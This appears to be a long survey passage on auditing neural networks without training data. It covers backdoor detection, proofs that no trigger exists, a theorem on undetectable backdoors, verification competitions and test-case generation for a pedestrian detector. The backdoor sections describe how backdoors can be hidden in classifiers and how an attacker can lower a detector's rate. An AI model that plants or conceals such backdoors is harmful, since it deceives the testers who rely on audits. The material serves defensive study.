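One method for detecting backdoors relies on the assumption that a backdoored classifier must give the trigger priority over an image's normal features, and that this leaves traces in its later layers. The program cuts the network at a middle layer. For each class, it searches for artificial internal values that make the later layers as confident as possible of that class, then records how much probability those values give to every other class. If a class receives unusually high probability from the values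 found for other classes, it may be the target of a backdoor.

To measure this, the program calculates the average probability v that each class receives from the others, and compares the highest average with the upper and lower quartiles, Q₃ and Q₁:

$$M = \frac{\max(v) - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

One clean network had an M of 0.96, and one with a backdoor had an M of 3.68. Another backdoored network had an M of only 0.40, because the backdoor raised one class about as much as natural similarity (between cats and dogs, for example) had already raised another. Fu and colleagues therefore measure how far M is from a typical value for clean networks, in either direction.

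The experiments used thousands of clean and backdoored classifiers trained on four image collections. The table shows the percentage of backdoored classifiers that the method detected while raising false alarms on at most 5 per cent of the clean ones. The ranges cover the results for the four collections.

| Trigger | Backdoor affects all classes | Backdoor affects chosen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97–99 | 71–89 |
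| Faint pattern over the whole image | 73–99 | 70–76 |
| Photo filter | 79–100 | 72–84 |

These figures assume the tester knows what kind of backdoor to look for and sets the alarm level to suit it. When Fu and colleagues used one alarm level for all the networks and attacks, the method caught 65 per cent of the backdoored networks and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of the clean ones. The best of the five rival methods caught 33 per cent, even though it had clean examples.

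Suppose that 100 of 10,000 delivered networks contain a backdoor. The method would flag 65 of them along with 396 clean networks, so only about one in seven flagged networks would have a backdoor. About 0.4 per cent of the networks that passed would have one, compared with 1 per cent of all those delivered, so a pass makes a backdoor less likely but is far from proof that there is none.

The method also depends on data more than it seems to. Fu and colleagues set the alarm level using networks already known to be clean or backdoored, and training those networks requires data. The method works less well for tasks with few classes, because it looks for one class that stands out from the rest, and a pedestrian detector may have only one class. In one experiment, an attacker who knew the method could reduce the detection rate to 44 per cent, although the backdoor then rarely worked.

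#### Proving that a trigger does not exist

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) try to prove that a network has no backdoor of a stated kind. They consider triggers of limited size, such as a 3-by-3-pixel patch, that sit in the same place on every image and work on at least a fraction θ of images.

The program draws a random sample of K images and tries to prove, from the weights, that no single patch could make the network give the target answer for all of them. If a trigger with success rate θ existed, it would work on all K images with probability about θᴷ. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 0.59, so at most about 41 per cent of samples could be free of a working trigger. If the program keeps finding samples with no working trigger, it can eventually rule out the backdoor at a chosen error rate. For one small network and one target digit, this took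 95 rounds.

Pham and Sun first tested the core of the method on 51 networks that read handwritten digits, with ten possible target digits each. In 455 of the 510 cases, the program proved that no trigger existed for a fixed set of 100 images. They tried the full method, with random sampling, on only six networks because of the computing time, and many runs reached their limit of up to ten hours without an answer. In one network trained on clean data, the program found patches that worked on at least 80 per cent of images for two of the target digits. Nobody had planted these patches, but they would be as useful to an attacker as a real backdoor.

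The method needs sample images, but not the training images, so a tester could photograph or handwrite new ones. Its main limits are the size of the network and the narrow definition of a trigger. A 3-by-3 patch has 676 possible positions on a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, and more than 2 million on the image from the car's camera. Pham and Sun also exclude triggers that vary with the image, which are much harder to rule out.

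#### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors escape every practical test. In their setting, a dishonest developer delivers either a clean network or one with a backdoor, and the tester must decide which it is. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

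The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. Under this assumption, a developer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that a tester with black-box access to both the clean and altered versions would not find a single input on which they differ. The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from a tester who reads the weights.

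The theorem for white-box access covers a much narrower group of networks, which have one hidden layer of random weights and in which training adjusts only the output weights. If continuous learning with errors, a problem from cryptography, has no efficient solution, the tester cannot tell the two versions apart even with all the weights and the complete training data. The developer tampers only with the random numbers at the start and then trains normally on clean data, so inspecting the data would reveal nothing wrong.

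To guard against this kind of backdoor, the tester would therefore need control over the random numbers, for example by choosing the seed and checking that the developer used it. Having the training data would not be enough. The white-box theorem does not cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, such as the collision networks or a typical pedestrian detector. Whether backdoors can be hidden equally well in those networks is an open question.

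The theorem also limits what proofs can achieve. In a network with such a backdoor, a small change to any input can alter the answer, so a correct verification program will never certify the network as robust. If an efficient program certified the clean version, it would distinguish the two networks, which the theorem rules out. For these networks, a correct and efficient program must therefore nearly always fail to certify the clean version as well.

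### How much access should a tester have?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers with only black-box access will miss too much. They can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily overlook backdoors and other rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying fault. With the weights, testers can calculate which change to an input would push the network towards a mistake, instead of finding it by trial and error.

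Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. To protect trade secrets, they suggest letting testers run any analysis on the network but preventing them from copying its weights.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, look for a rule that regulators could apply to many companies and conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. This access reveals no source code or data and costs relatively little, and auditors can reuse the same test after the developer changes its training process. They add that a wrong output is clear evidence about the system itself, whereas evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. For example, a tester who photographs a wheelchair user and sees no box has observed the detector fail, whereas finding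 no wheelchair users in the training data would only give the tester a reason to suspect it.

The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur write that black-box access is not always sufficient and cannot show, for example, whether a developer followed good practice. They propose that the parties first agree on the claim to be tested and the acceptable error rates, then work out what further access the test requires. Casper and colleagues also tie the level of access to the level of scrutiny. The two papers differ on how much access an audit normally needs. Cen and Alur think full access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because an audit meant for many systems cannot be tailored to each one.

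That argument is weaker for a tester who examines a single safety-critical network and has time to tailor the work to it. This tester needs the weights for proofs and for methods like that of Fu and colleagues. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Without that disclosure, a buyer who reads "no backdoor found" cannot tell whether the tester analysed the weights or only ran the network on a few thousand ordinary pictures.

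## Which requirements can be proved from the weights?

A tester who has the weights can sometimes prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has ever tried. This is formal verification. The requirement takes the form of a partial specification, with a condition P on the input x and a condition Q on the output f(x), and the tester has to show that

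$$\text{for all } x:\quad P(x) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x))$$

The proof needs the weights and the specification, but no data.

For the head-on property of the collision networks, P consists of the ranges for the five inputs, and Q rules out "clear of conflict". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, state that the public collision networks choose the advisory with the lowest score. Q therefore requires some other advisory to score lower than "clear of conflict".

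### A proof for two neurons

The main methods are easiest to see on a network small enough to check by hand. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons whose outputs are added together:

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1. Trying a million inputs would not prove this, because infinitely many would remain.

The quickest method is bound propagation, which works out the range of each neuron separately and carries these bounds from one layer to the next. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second neuron, so y is at most 2. This bound is too high to prove the requirement because the method treats the neurons separately, and they cannot both output 1 at once. When x₁ is 1, the first neuron outputs 1 only if x₂ is 0, and the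 second only if x₂ is 1.

A better bound keeps track of the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, a straight line above the neuron's bent function. Putting this line in place of both neurons gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} \;=\; x_1 + \frac{1}{2} \;\le\; 1.5$$

Here x₂ cancels out, and the bound falls from 2 to 1.5. That is still not enough.

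The proof succeeds if the tester splits the problem according to which neurons are active, meaning that they pass on a positive value:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Value of y | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero or active | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 |
| Active | Zero | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Active | Active | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |

These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1. When the first neuron is zero, the program doesn't need to split on the second, because the simple bound already proves that y is at most 1. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the program calculates a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and repeats this for each unresolved part.

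A program can also split the ranges of the inputs. If it divides the square of possible inputs into smaller squares with sides of length h, the simple bounds show that y is at most 1 + h. Reducing h brings this bound arbitrarily close to 1, but the bound always stays above 1. Programs often split the input ranges when a network has few inputs and split the neurons in larger networks.

Other programs search directly for an input that satisfies P but breaks Q. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, Marabou, which turns the network and the negated requirement into a set of equations and inequalities, then repeatedly adjusts any variable that breaks one of them. If the program can show that no solution exists, the requirement holds. In the small example, it would look for an input with y above 1. With both neurons active, this would need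 2x₁ − 1 > 1, so x₁ would have to be above 1, which is outside the permitted range.

A requirement can be true even if a verification program fails to prove it. The bounds of 2 and 1.5 both failed to prove the limit of 1, although it holds. They would also fail to prove a limit of 0.9, but that requirement would be false because inputs of 1 and 0.5 give y = 1. Only a counterexample like this refutes a requirement. A verification program can therefore return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. If a tester writes only "not verified", readers can't tell whether the program found a counterexample or returned no answer.

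### Proofs for the collision networks

Each collision network has 300 hidden neurons, so there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons. But many neurons stay in the same state throughout a limited region. Once bound propagation has identified these neurons, the program only has to split the others.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early program of this kind, and used it on ten properties of the collision networks (some accounts count nine). According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The same properties are now a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition where research groups run their verification programs on shared problems. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 tasks.

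In 2026, three programs solved all 186 tasks, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved the requirement in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so the public networks violate about a quarter of the requirements in this set. Katz's group extended the first four properties to all 45 networks only in later work, so some of the violations may involve networks that the property wasn't originally meant for. A tester would have to examine each counterexample to decide how serious it is.

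Most of the proofs depend on splitting. SuperSimple, a basic program that one of the organisers wrote as a baseline, searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but proved only 54 of the 139 true requirements.

The competition also gives a rare comparison with black-box access. SobolBox, a program that uses only inputs and outputs, found 42 of the 47 counterexamples. This suggests that a good search without the weights can find most of the faults in a network with five inputs, but it cannot prove that there are none. SobolBox reported that 115 requirements held, but it inferred this from the highest and lowest outputs it had found. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", and two of its answers on another set of tasks were wrong.

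None of these results needed the lookup table that the networks were trained on. But the properties don't require the networks to match the table, so proving them would not reveal the disagreements between the networks and the table that Boniol and colleagues found.

### How large a network can the programs handle?

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It combines straight-line bounds like the one above with branch and bound, and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. The table shows the best result for some of the task sets. "Inputs" is the number of values that can vary.

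| Task set | Weights | Inputs | Tasks | Solved, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100 |
| Collision networks | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100 |
| Generated road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95 |
| Digits and other small pictures | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 84 |
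| CIFAR-100, small pictures in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80 |

The difficulty depends on how many inputs can vary, as well as on the number of weights. The networks for road images have up to 68 million weights, but only five inputs vary, because a generating network turns those five numbers into the picture. For CIFAR-100, every colour value of every pixel can vary.

These percentages do not estimate how often a proof would succeed on ordinary pictures. The researchers who proposed the CIFAR-100 tasks removed pictures that a simple method could verify, which made the set harder. Other tasks use networks trained to make proofs easier.

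Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test pictures for each of six classifiers, and his results give a better idea of how much can be proved about such networks. One classifier was correct on 83.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures. For 66.0 per cent, the program proved that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 of its 255 steps. It reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds on another 6.6 per cent. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, was correct on only 57.2 per cent of the pictures and was proved to stay correct on 35.5 per cent.

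Whether a tester can prove robustness depends partly on how the developer trained the network. A buyer who wants such a proof should therefore ask for it before training begins and set a minimum accuracy. Measuring robustness and accuracy also requires labelled pictures, which can be new but which the tester must obtain separately.

The competition also includes an object detector, which is closer to the pedestrian case. It is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network in place of its main part. It takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels and considers 845 possible boxes. The requirement is that at least one box still finds the same object with enough confidence after limited changes to the picture. The car's camera produces images with about 770 times as many pixels. A tester should therefore not expect a proof for the full pedestrian detector, even for small changes to a single image.

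### Errors in the verification programs

The verification program can itself be wrong. A tester can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof may rest on millions of calculations, too many for a person to follow.

In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such results, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN 1. Agate had 955, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months mostly with an AI coding assistant.

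These counts probably miss some errors, because the organisers usually discover a false proof only when another program finds a counterexample for the same task. Some tasks therefore have answers the organisers already know. One set consists of 100 logic puzzles translated into networks, half with a solution and half without. Another contains hidden counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find.

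Rounding causes further problems. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds each result. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on which software runs the network.

A tester can reduce these risks by running two independently written programs and requiring a margin, for example by proving that y is at most 0.99 when the limit is 1. In the longer term, the organisers want programs to produce a full proof that a separate checker can confirm. Until then, a test report should name the program, its version and the precision of its arithmetic.

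### Why pictures are harder to specify

The main difficulty with images is writing P in terms of pixel values, and faster programs would not remove it. Anyone who could define every image of a pedestrian that way would already have a pedestrian detector.

The tester could avoid this by allowing every possible combination of pixel values. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) tried this with small networks that read handwritten digits, requiring a network's confidence to exceed a limit whenever it gave a certain answer. Marabou found counterexamples, but they were mostly random noise, and none looked like a picture from the original collection. They show that the networks violate the requirement as written, but a car's camera will almost never produce such an image, so counterexamples like these give the tester little reason to reject the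 network.

#### Small regions around known pictures

The usual solution is a robustness requirement, in which P covers only small changes to a picture whose correct label is known. The picture provides a realistic, labelled example, which the tester could not write down. Geng and colleagues call this approach "data as specification".

The regions are too small for us to learn much about new pictures from them. Researchers usually measure the change to a picture by the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Geng and colleagues compared all pairs of pictures of the same digit in the MNIST collection. Even the closest pair for each digit differed by much more than 0.05, the largest change in the 2021 competition. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels almost white, a difference of nearly 1.

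Larger regions do not solve the problem, because they soon include pictures that the network misreads. One training picture of the digit 1 had an altered version within 0.2 that the network read as an 8. A genuine 1 from the test set was more than 0.2 away from the same training picture, so a region large enough to include it would also include the misread version, and the proof would fail. Geng and colleagues conclude that proofs around the training pictures cover 0 per cent of the test pictures.

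An outside tester can place such regions around new photographs without the training data. Each proof is valid, but it assumes that the label is right and that small pixel changes are the ones that matter. It does not cover a photograph of the same pedestrian one step further to the left.

#### Values inside the network

A proof can also start in the middle of the network. Engineers run the training images through the first layers, record the values that reach a chosen layer, and enclose them in a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape with one dimension for each value the layer receives. They then try to prove the requirement for every point in this shape. The remaining layers may be small enough for a verification program to handle even if the whole network is not. In operation, a monitor has to check that each new image produces values inside the polyhedron, since the proof does not apply outside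 it.

The method replaces a description of realistic pictures with a record of the activations that the training pictures produce in the network. A tester with white-box access could make a similar record from new photographs, but would still have to collect enough of them. If the shape enclosing the recorded activations is too small, the monitor will reject many ordinary street scenes. If it is too large, it will contain many points that no real picture produces, and the proof will fail if even one of them violates the requirement.

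Geng and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron was active. For each digit, they ran the training pictures through the network and counted how often each neuron was active. The pattern for that digit required a neuron to be active if it was active for at least 99 per cent of the pictures, and inactive if it was active for at most 1 per cent. All other neurons could be either. They then used Marabou to try to prove that the network gives the right digit for every input that produces the pattern, however much its pixels differ from those of any known picture.

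For the digit 1, the proof succeeded, and 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1 produced the pattern. The paper's claim to cover 84 per cent of MNIST comes from this result and applies only to the digit 1. For the other digits, between 71 and 82 per cent of the test pictures produced their digit's pattern.

The results depend on the 99 per cent threshold, which is the share of a digit's training pictures for which a neuron must behave the same way. When Geng and colleagues raised it to 100 per cent, fewer neurons qualified and the patterns became looser. The pattern for 1 then covered 99 per cent of the test pictures of a 1, but also eight pictures of other digits. Worse, they could construct inputs that fitted the patterns of any two digits at once. With the threshold at 95 per cent, the pattern for 1 covered only 40 per cent of the test pictures of a 1.

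The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. Geng and colleagues tested seven pictures and combined the pattern with a limit on the pixel changes. At a limit of 0.12, with the threshold lowered to 90 per cent, Marabou completed the proof for three of them. Each proof ruled out only one of the nine wrong answers for its picture.

Activation patterns are practical because anyone with the weights can check whether a new picture fits a proven pattern. But the pattern comes from the network under test, so a proof that the network answers "1" whenever its neurons respond in a certain way still relies on the assumption that pictures producing this response really show a 1. At the 99 per cent threshold, 24 of the 10,000 test pictures fitted the pattern of a digit other than their label. If a detector has learned to treat wheelchair users as background, pictures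 of them may fit its pattern for an empty road, and the proof would then confirm the wrong answer.

### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues let another network supply P. In their example, a network f controls a car and has to brake at stop signs. They train a separate network g to recognise stop signs. The requirement becomes:

$$\text{for all } x:\quad g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

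The program converts both networks into equations and searches for an image that g accepts as a stop sign but for which f does not brake. Existing verification programs can do this with few changes.

An outside tester can use this method because training g does not require the developer's data. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on a different dataset, and preferably with a different design, so that the two networks do not share errors. They also suggest that regulators or testing organisations could publish reference networks.

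The proof depends on g recognising everything that matters. Suppose a tester trains g to recognise pedestrians and proves that the car's detector finds every person that g finds. If g sometimes mistakes a signpost for a person, the program may return a signpost as a counterexample, which wastes time but does not lead to a false proof. If g misses wheelchair users, the proof does not cover them. A g that never answered "yes" would let any detector pass. The tester should therefore adjust g to answer "yes" in doubtful cases, then measure its misses on labelled pictures, especially of rare groups. This measurement gives only statistical support for the proof's main assumption.

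The experiments used very small networks. For handwritten digits, both f and g had three hidden layers of ten neurons. The requirement was that f must name a digit whenever g recognised it. The program found a counterexample in every case except one that timed out. For traffic signs, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, it proved the corresponding requirement for all the networks. The researchers suspect that the low resolution made this possible. The program has to analyse two networks at once, which makes the calculation larger, so the method is not yet practical for a full-size detector.

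Xie and colleagues also used a second network to exclude noise. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, usually with poor results on inputs unlike its training examples. They counted only pictures that the autoencoder could reproduce closely, and the counterexamples then looked much more like digits. This method still depends indirectly on training data, because the autoencoder learned from the same kind of pictures as the network under test. A tester could instead train an autoencoder on new street photographs, but the proof would then depend on the assumption that these photographs represent the operating domain. A network that generates pictures can serve a similar purpose, as in the competition's road images.

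### Requirements for the whole input space

Some requirements should hold for every input, so they can be checked without deciding which inputs are realistic. Researchers call these global specifications, as opposed to local ones, which apply only to inputs near one known input.

Verification works best when the inputs are measured quantities with known limits. In the competition's tasks on control systems, for example, each network has to satisfy two safety conditions in every state the system can reach within stated limits. These networks have two to six inputs, and the best programs settled all 12 tasks, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

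Many global specifications compare two runs of the same network. A fairness requirement, for example, can demand that two loan applicants who differ only in sex receive the same decision:

$$\text{if } x \text{ and } x' \text{ differ only in the sensitive feature, then } f(x) = f(x')$$

This needs no correct answers and no examples of applicants. Another common requirement is that the output must not fall when a certain input rises. The competition's standard file format could not express comparisons between runs or between networks until a new version in 2026. That year's competition added 50 such tasks, which test how the collision networks respond to rising or falling inputs.

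A tester could also compare an updated network with the last version that passed. If their outputs never differ by more than a small amount, the earlier results largely still apply. Xie and colleagues checked whether pairs of small networks agreed to within 0.05 to 0.14 on every possible input, and found a counterexample for every pair. However, they had not trained the networks to agree, and the inputs included noise, so a network and a slightly updated version of it might agree more closely on realistic inputs.

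For pictures, a global specification can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a person detector must never change its answer when the pixels change slightly. A series of slight changes can make the person in a picture gradually fade away. A detector that classifies the first and last pictures correctly must change its answer somewhere in that series, which breaks the rule. Only a network that always gives the same answer could satisfy it. The tester therefore has to exempt doubtful pictures, and deciding which ones are doubtful again requires examples or human judgement.

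### Requirements in everyday language

A buyer is more likely to write "the detector must find a person whose legs are hidden" than a set of limits on pixel values. In *Talking with Verifiers*, Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) convert such sentences into tasks for a verification program. One of their examples requires a network to classify a bird correctly even when something covers its beak.

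The tester supplies the sentence and a picture. A language model first extracts the object, "beak", and the change, "cover". An open-vocabulary detector, which can look for objects described in words, then marks the beak in the picture. If the tester confirms the marked area, the software creates a task in which only the pixels in that area can vary, and an ordinary verification program tries to solve it.

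The researchers tested the translation with a network that identifies 200 bird species. The language models extracted the right object in 85 to 98 per cent of the sentences and the right change in 95 to 98 per cent. The detector was much less reliable at marking the object, succeeding in 55 per cent of cases with its best settings. At least one of the four combinations of settings succeeded in 83 per cent of cases, but a person would have to pick out the correct result.

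Elboher and colleagues write that users can apply existing verification programs in this way "without sacrificing soundness or completeness". This holds only for the last step. If the detector marks the wing instead of the beak, the program may produce a valid proof about the wing. The tester's approval is therefore part of the evidence, and someone should record it with the marked picture.

For the pedestrian detector, the method could help with the occlusion limit. The tester would photograph a person, mark an area covering up to a third of the body, and ask for a proof that the detector still finds the person whatever appears in that area. Such a proof would cover a shopping bag, a parked bicycle, a dog and every pattern of noise. A counterexample would be less informative, because the program might find a pattern of coloured dots that never occurs on a street. The tester could then put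 real objects in front of the person and photograph the scene again.

The method needs no training data, but it always starts from a particular picture. A proof for one pedestrian at one crossing does not cover a different pedestrian or crossing, so the tester still has to decide which people, places and weather to photograph.

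## How can test cases be made without the training data?

A tester can choose scenes, produce pictures of them and decide the right answers without the developer's training data. However, several published methods use training data at some step, and a tester who uses one of them has to find a replacement for that data.

### From a requirement to test cases

The tester starts from the operating domain in the specification and lists the conditions that could affect the result, with a few values for each. Suppose the buyer has corrected the pedestrian requirement so that it covers wheelchair users. The tester might choose four conditions with three values each:

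| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Person | Adult on foot, child on foot, wheelchair user |
| Distance | 10, 18 or 25 metres |
| Light | Overcast, high sun, low sun |
| Hidden part of the body | None, lower third, one side |

All of these values lie within the requirement. Even the child at 25 metres is 53 pixels tall, just above the 50-pixel minimum.

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to combine the values. If that is too many scenes to produce, the tester can use pairwise testing, which needs only enough cases for every value of each condition to appear with every value of every other. Here nine are enough:

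| Case | Person | Distance | Light | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult | 10 m | Overcast | None |
| 2 | Adult | 18 m | High sun | Lower third |
| 3 | Adult | 25 m | Low sun | One side |
| 4 | Child | 10 m | High sun | One side |
| 5 | Child | 18 m | Low sun | None |
| 6 | Child | 25 m | Overcast | Lower third |
| 7 | Wheelchair user | 10 m | Low sun | Lower third |
| 8 | Wheelchair user | 18 m | Overcast | One side |
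| 9 | Wheelchair user | 25 m | High sun | None |

Fewer than nine test cases cannot cover every pair of values, because person and distance alone have nine combinations. The four conditions form 54 such pairs, and each appears exactly once in the table.

Pairwise testing relies on most failures depending on only one or two conditions. The nine cases contain only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. They include a child in low sun, a child at 25 metres, and an adult at 25 metres in low sun, but no child at 25 metres in low sun. If the detector fails only when all three conditions coincide, these cases will miss the failure. Covering every combination of three values would take 27 cases. A tester who considers one combination especially dangerous can add it to the nine.

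When a case fails, the tester can change one condition at a time to find out which conditions matter. Each case also needs many pictures, with different people, clothes and streets, because the requirement sets a miss rate, which can't be estimated well from one picture.

The tester can get the pictures by staging scenes in front of the same type of camera, searching new street recordings for matching scenes, or using a simulator or an image generator. Staged photographs are real, and the tester knows the right answers because they placed the person in the scene. But staging is slow, and some scenes, such as a child in front of a moving car, are too dangerous to stage.

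### Generating pictures from a written requirement

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make tests directly from requirements of the form "if this condition holds, the network shall do that". One requirement, based on Virginia traffic law, is that the driving network must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The requirement is deliberately weaker than the law, which also applies at longer distances and may require braking, so any network that breaks the requirement also breaks the law.

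Their software first labels the training images with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 metres" and "in the same lane". The researchers then select the images that satisfy the condition and use them to fine-tune Flux, a large public image generator. This extra training takes between 52 and 83 minutes per generator on average, depending on the image collection. Finally, they prompt the generator with the condition, run the network on the new pictures, and check its outputs against the second half of the requirement. Nobody has to label the new pictures if they match the prompt.

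The main experiments covered 19 requirements for networks that classify handwritten digits, recognise glasses on faces, or drive in a simulator. Separately trained classifiers labelled 91.9 per cent of the generated pictures as satisfying their condition; in the driving tests, the figure was 82.3 per cent. The networks failed tests for 17 of the 19 requirements.

Some of these failures were false. Mozumder and colleagues report false-positive rates below 11.5 per cent, but these are shares of all tests, including those the network passed. A tester investigating failures needs to know what share of them are false, and for one requirement it may have been nearly all. Under that requirement, the network had to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. The researchers examined 30 failures, and all 30 pictures showed a vehicle within that distance, so the network was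 right not to accelerate. After they removed pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the fine-tuning set, only one of 1,000 new tests failed.

Other failures revealed a weakness in a requirement. The network often did not slow down for a red or yellow light, but the light was far down the road in the failed tests the researchers examined. They suggest that a developer might limit the requirement to lights within 25 metres.

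An outside tester cannot fine-tune the generator this way, because the matching images come from the training data. Prompting Flux without fine-tuning gave less realistic driving pictures, in which the camera's viewpoint shifted up and down. The researchers also measured how closely the generated pictures matched the training pictures, with lower scores for closer matches. The driving pictures scored 0.11 to 0.31 without fine-tuning and 0.03 to 0.05 with it. The difference was much smaller for faces, probably because Flux had already been trained on a great many faces.

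The tester should therefore replace the training images with new photographs, preferably taken with the same type of camera on streets in the operating domain, and label them with the glossary terms. Some requirements in the study had fewer than 300 matching images, so collecting enough photographs may be feasible. With 300 photographs of wheelchair users, for example, the tester should run the detector on those first, since they are real, and then use the generator to vary the street, clothing and light.

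New photographs can be better than the developer's for fine-tuning a generator of test images. If the training data contains no wheelchair users, a generator fine-tuned on it will not learn what they look like from those images, so the tests could have the same gap as the network.

### Invalid test inputs

A failure matters to the buyer only if the input that causes it could occur in use. Early test generators often didn't check for this. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) examined three of them, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers.

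To identify invalid inputs, researchers trained a variational autoencoder, which can estimate how probable a new image is, on the same data as the networks under test. For handwritten digits, they set the limit between valid and invalid using pictures of clothing as examples of invalid inputs. By this standard, 42 per cent of the generated tests were invalid on average, including every test from DeepConcolic.

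The invalid tests also distorted neuron coverage, the share of neurons that exceed a chosen activation level at least once during testing. The measure is modelled on code coverage in ordinary software, where tests that execute more of the program are usually more thorough. In one network that recognises digits, which has 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 69.2 per cent of the neurons. Adding 100 invalid tests raised coverage to 80.8 per cent, so a buyer who saw only the coverage figures would think the tests had improved.

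Dola and colleagues then changed DeepXplore's search so that it also favoured inputs to which the autoencoder assigned a high probability. For the digit networks, the changed search produced 5.6 times as many valid tests from the same starting pictures.

An outside tester would have to train the autoencoder on other pictures and should not rely on it completely. The autoencoder measures whether an image resembles its training pictures, not whether the image could be real. If those pictures show only people on foot, it may reject a genuine photograph of a wheelchair user. It can also accept images unlike the ones it was trained on. Dola and colleagues mention that an autoencoder trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 can give higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of pictures it was trained on.

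#### Changing pictures inside a generator

Newer methods make test cases in a generator's latent space, the set of internal codes from which it builds images. A small change to a code can alter the shape of a digit and still give a plausible image, whereas random changes to pixels usually look like noise.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes a method that converts a picture into its code, moves the code a limited distance towards that of a picture from another class, and turns the result back into an image. A handwritten 8 moved slightly towards a 9 should still look like an 8, but the network may classify it with less confidence. In tests with five image collections and ten networks, the method found more failures, and more varied ones, than three earlier latent-space methods. One of those, CIT4DNN, applies combinatorial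 testing to the codes. Duan and colleagues count a changed answer as a sign of instability, not as proof that the new answer is wrong.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied the trade-off between realism and variety. They pull each code w towards the average code w̄:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

With ψ = 1, the code is unchanged, and smaller values make the picture more typical. For each setting, two people judged whether each of 25 pictures was still a valid example of its class. All of these pictures had changed the network's answer and passed an automatic similarity check. The table compares ψ = 1 with ψ = 0.6. Diversity is the average visual difference between the valid pictures.

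| Pictures | Valid, ψ = 1 | Valid, ψ = 0.6 | Diversity, ψ = 1 | Diversity, ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Clothing | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 0.424 | 0.383 |

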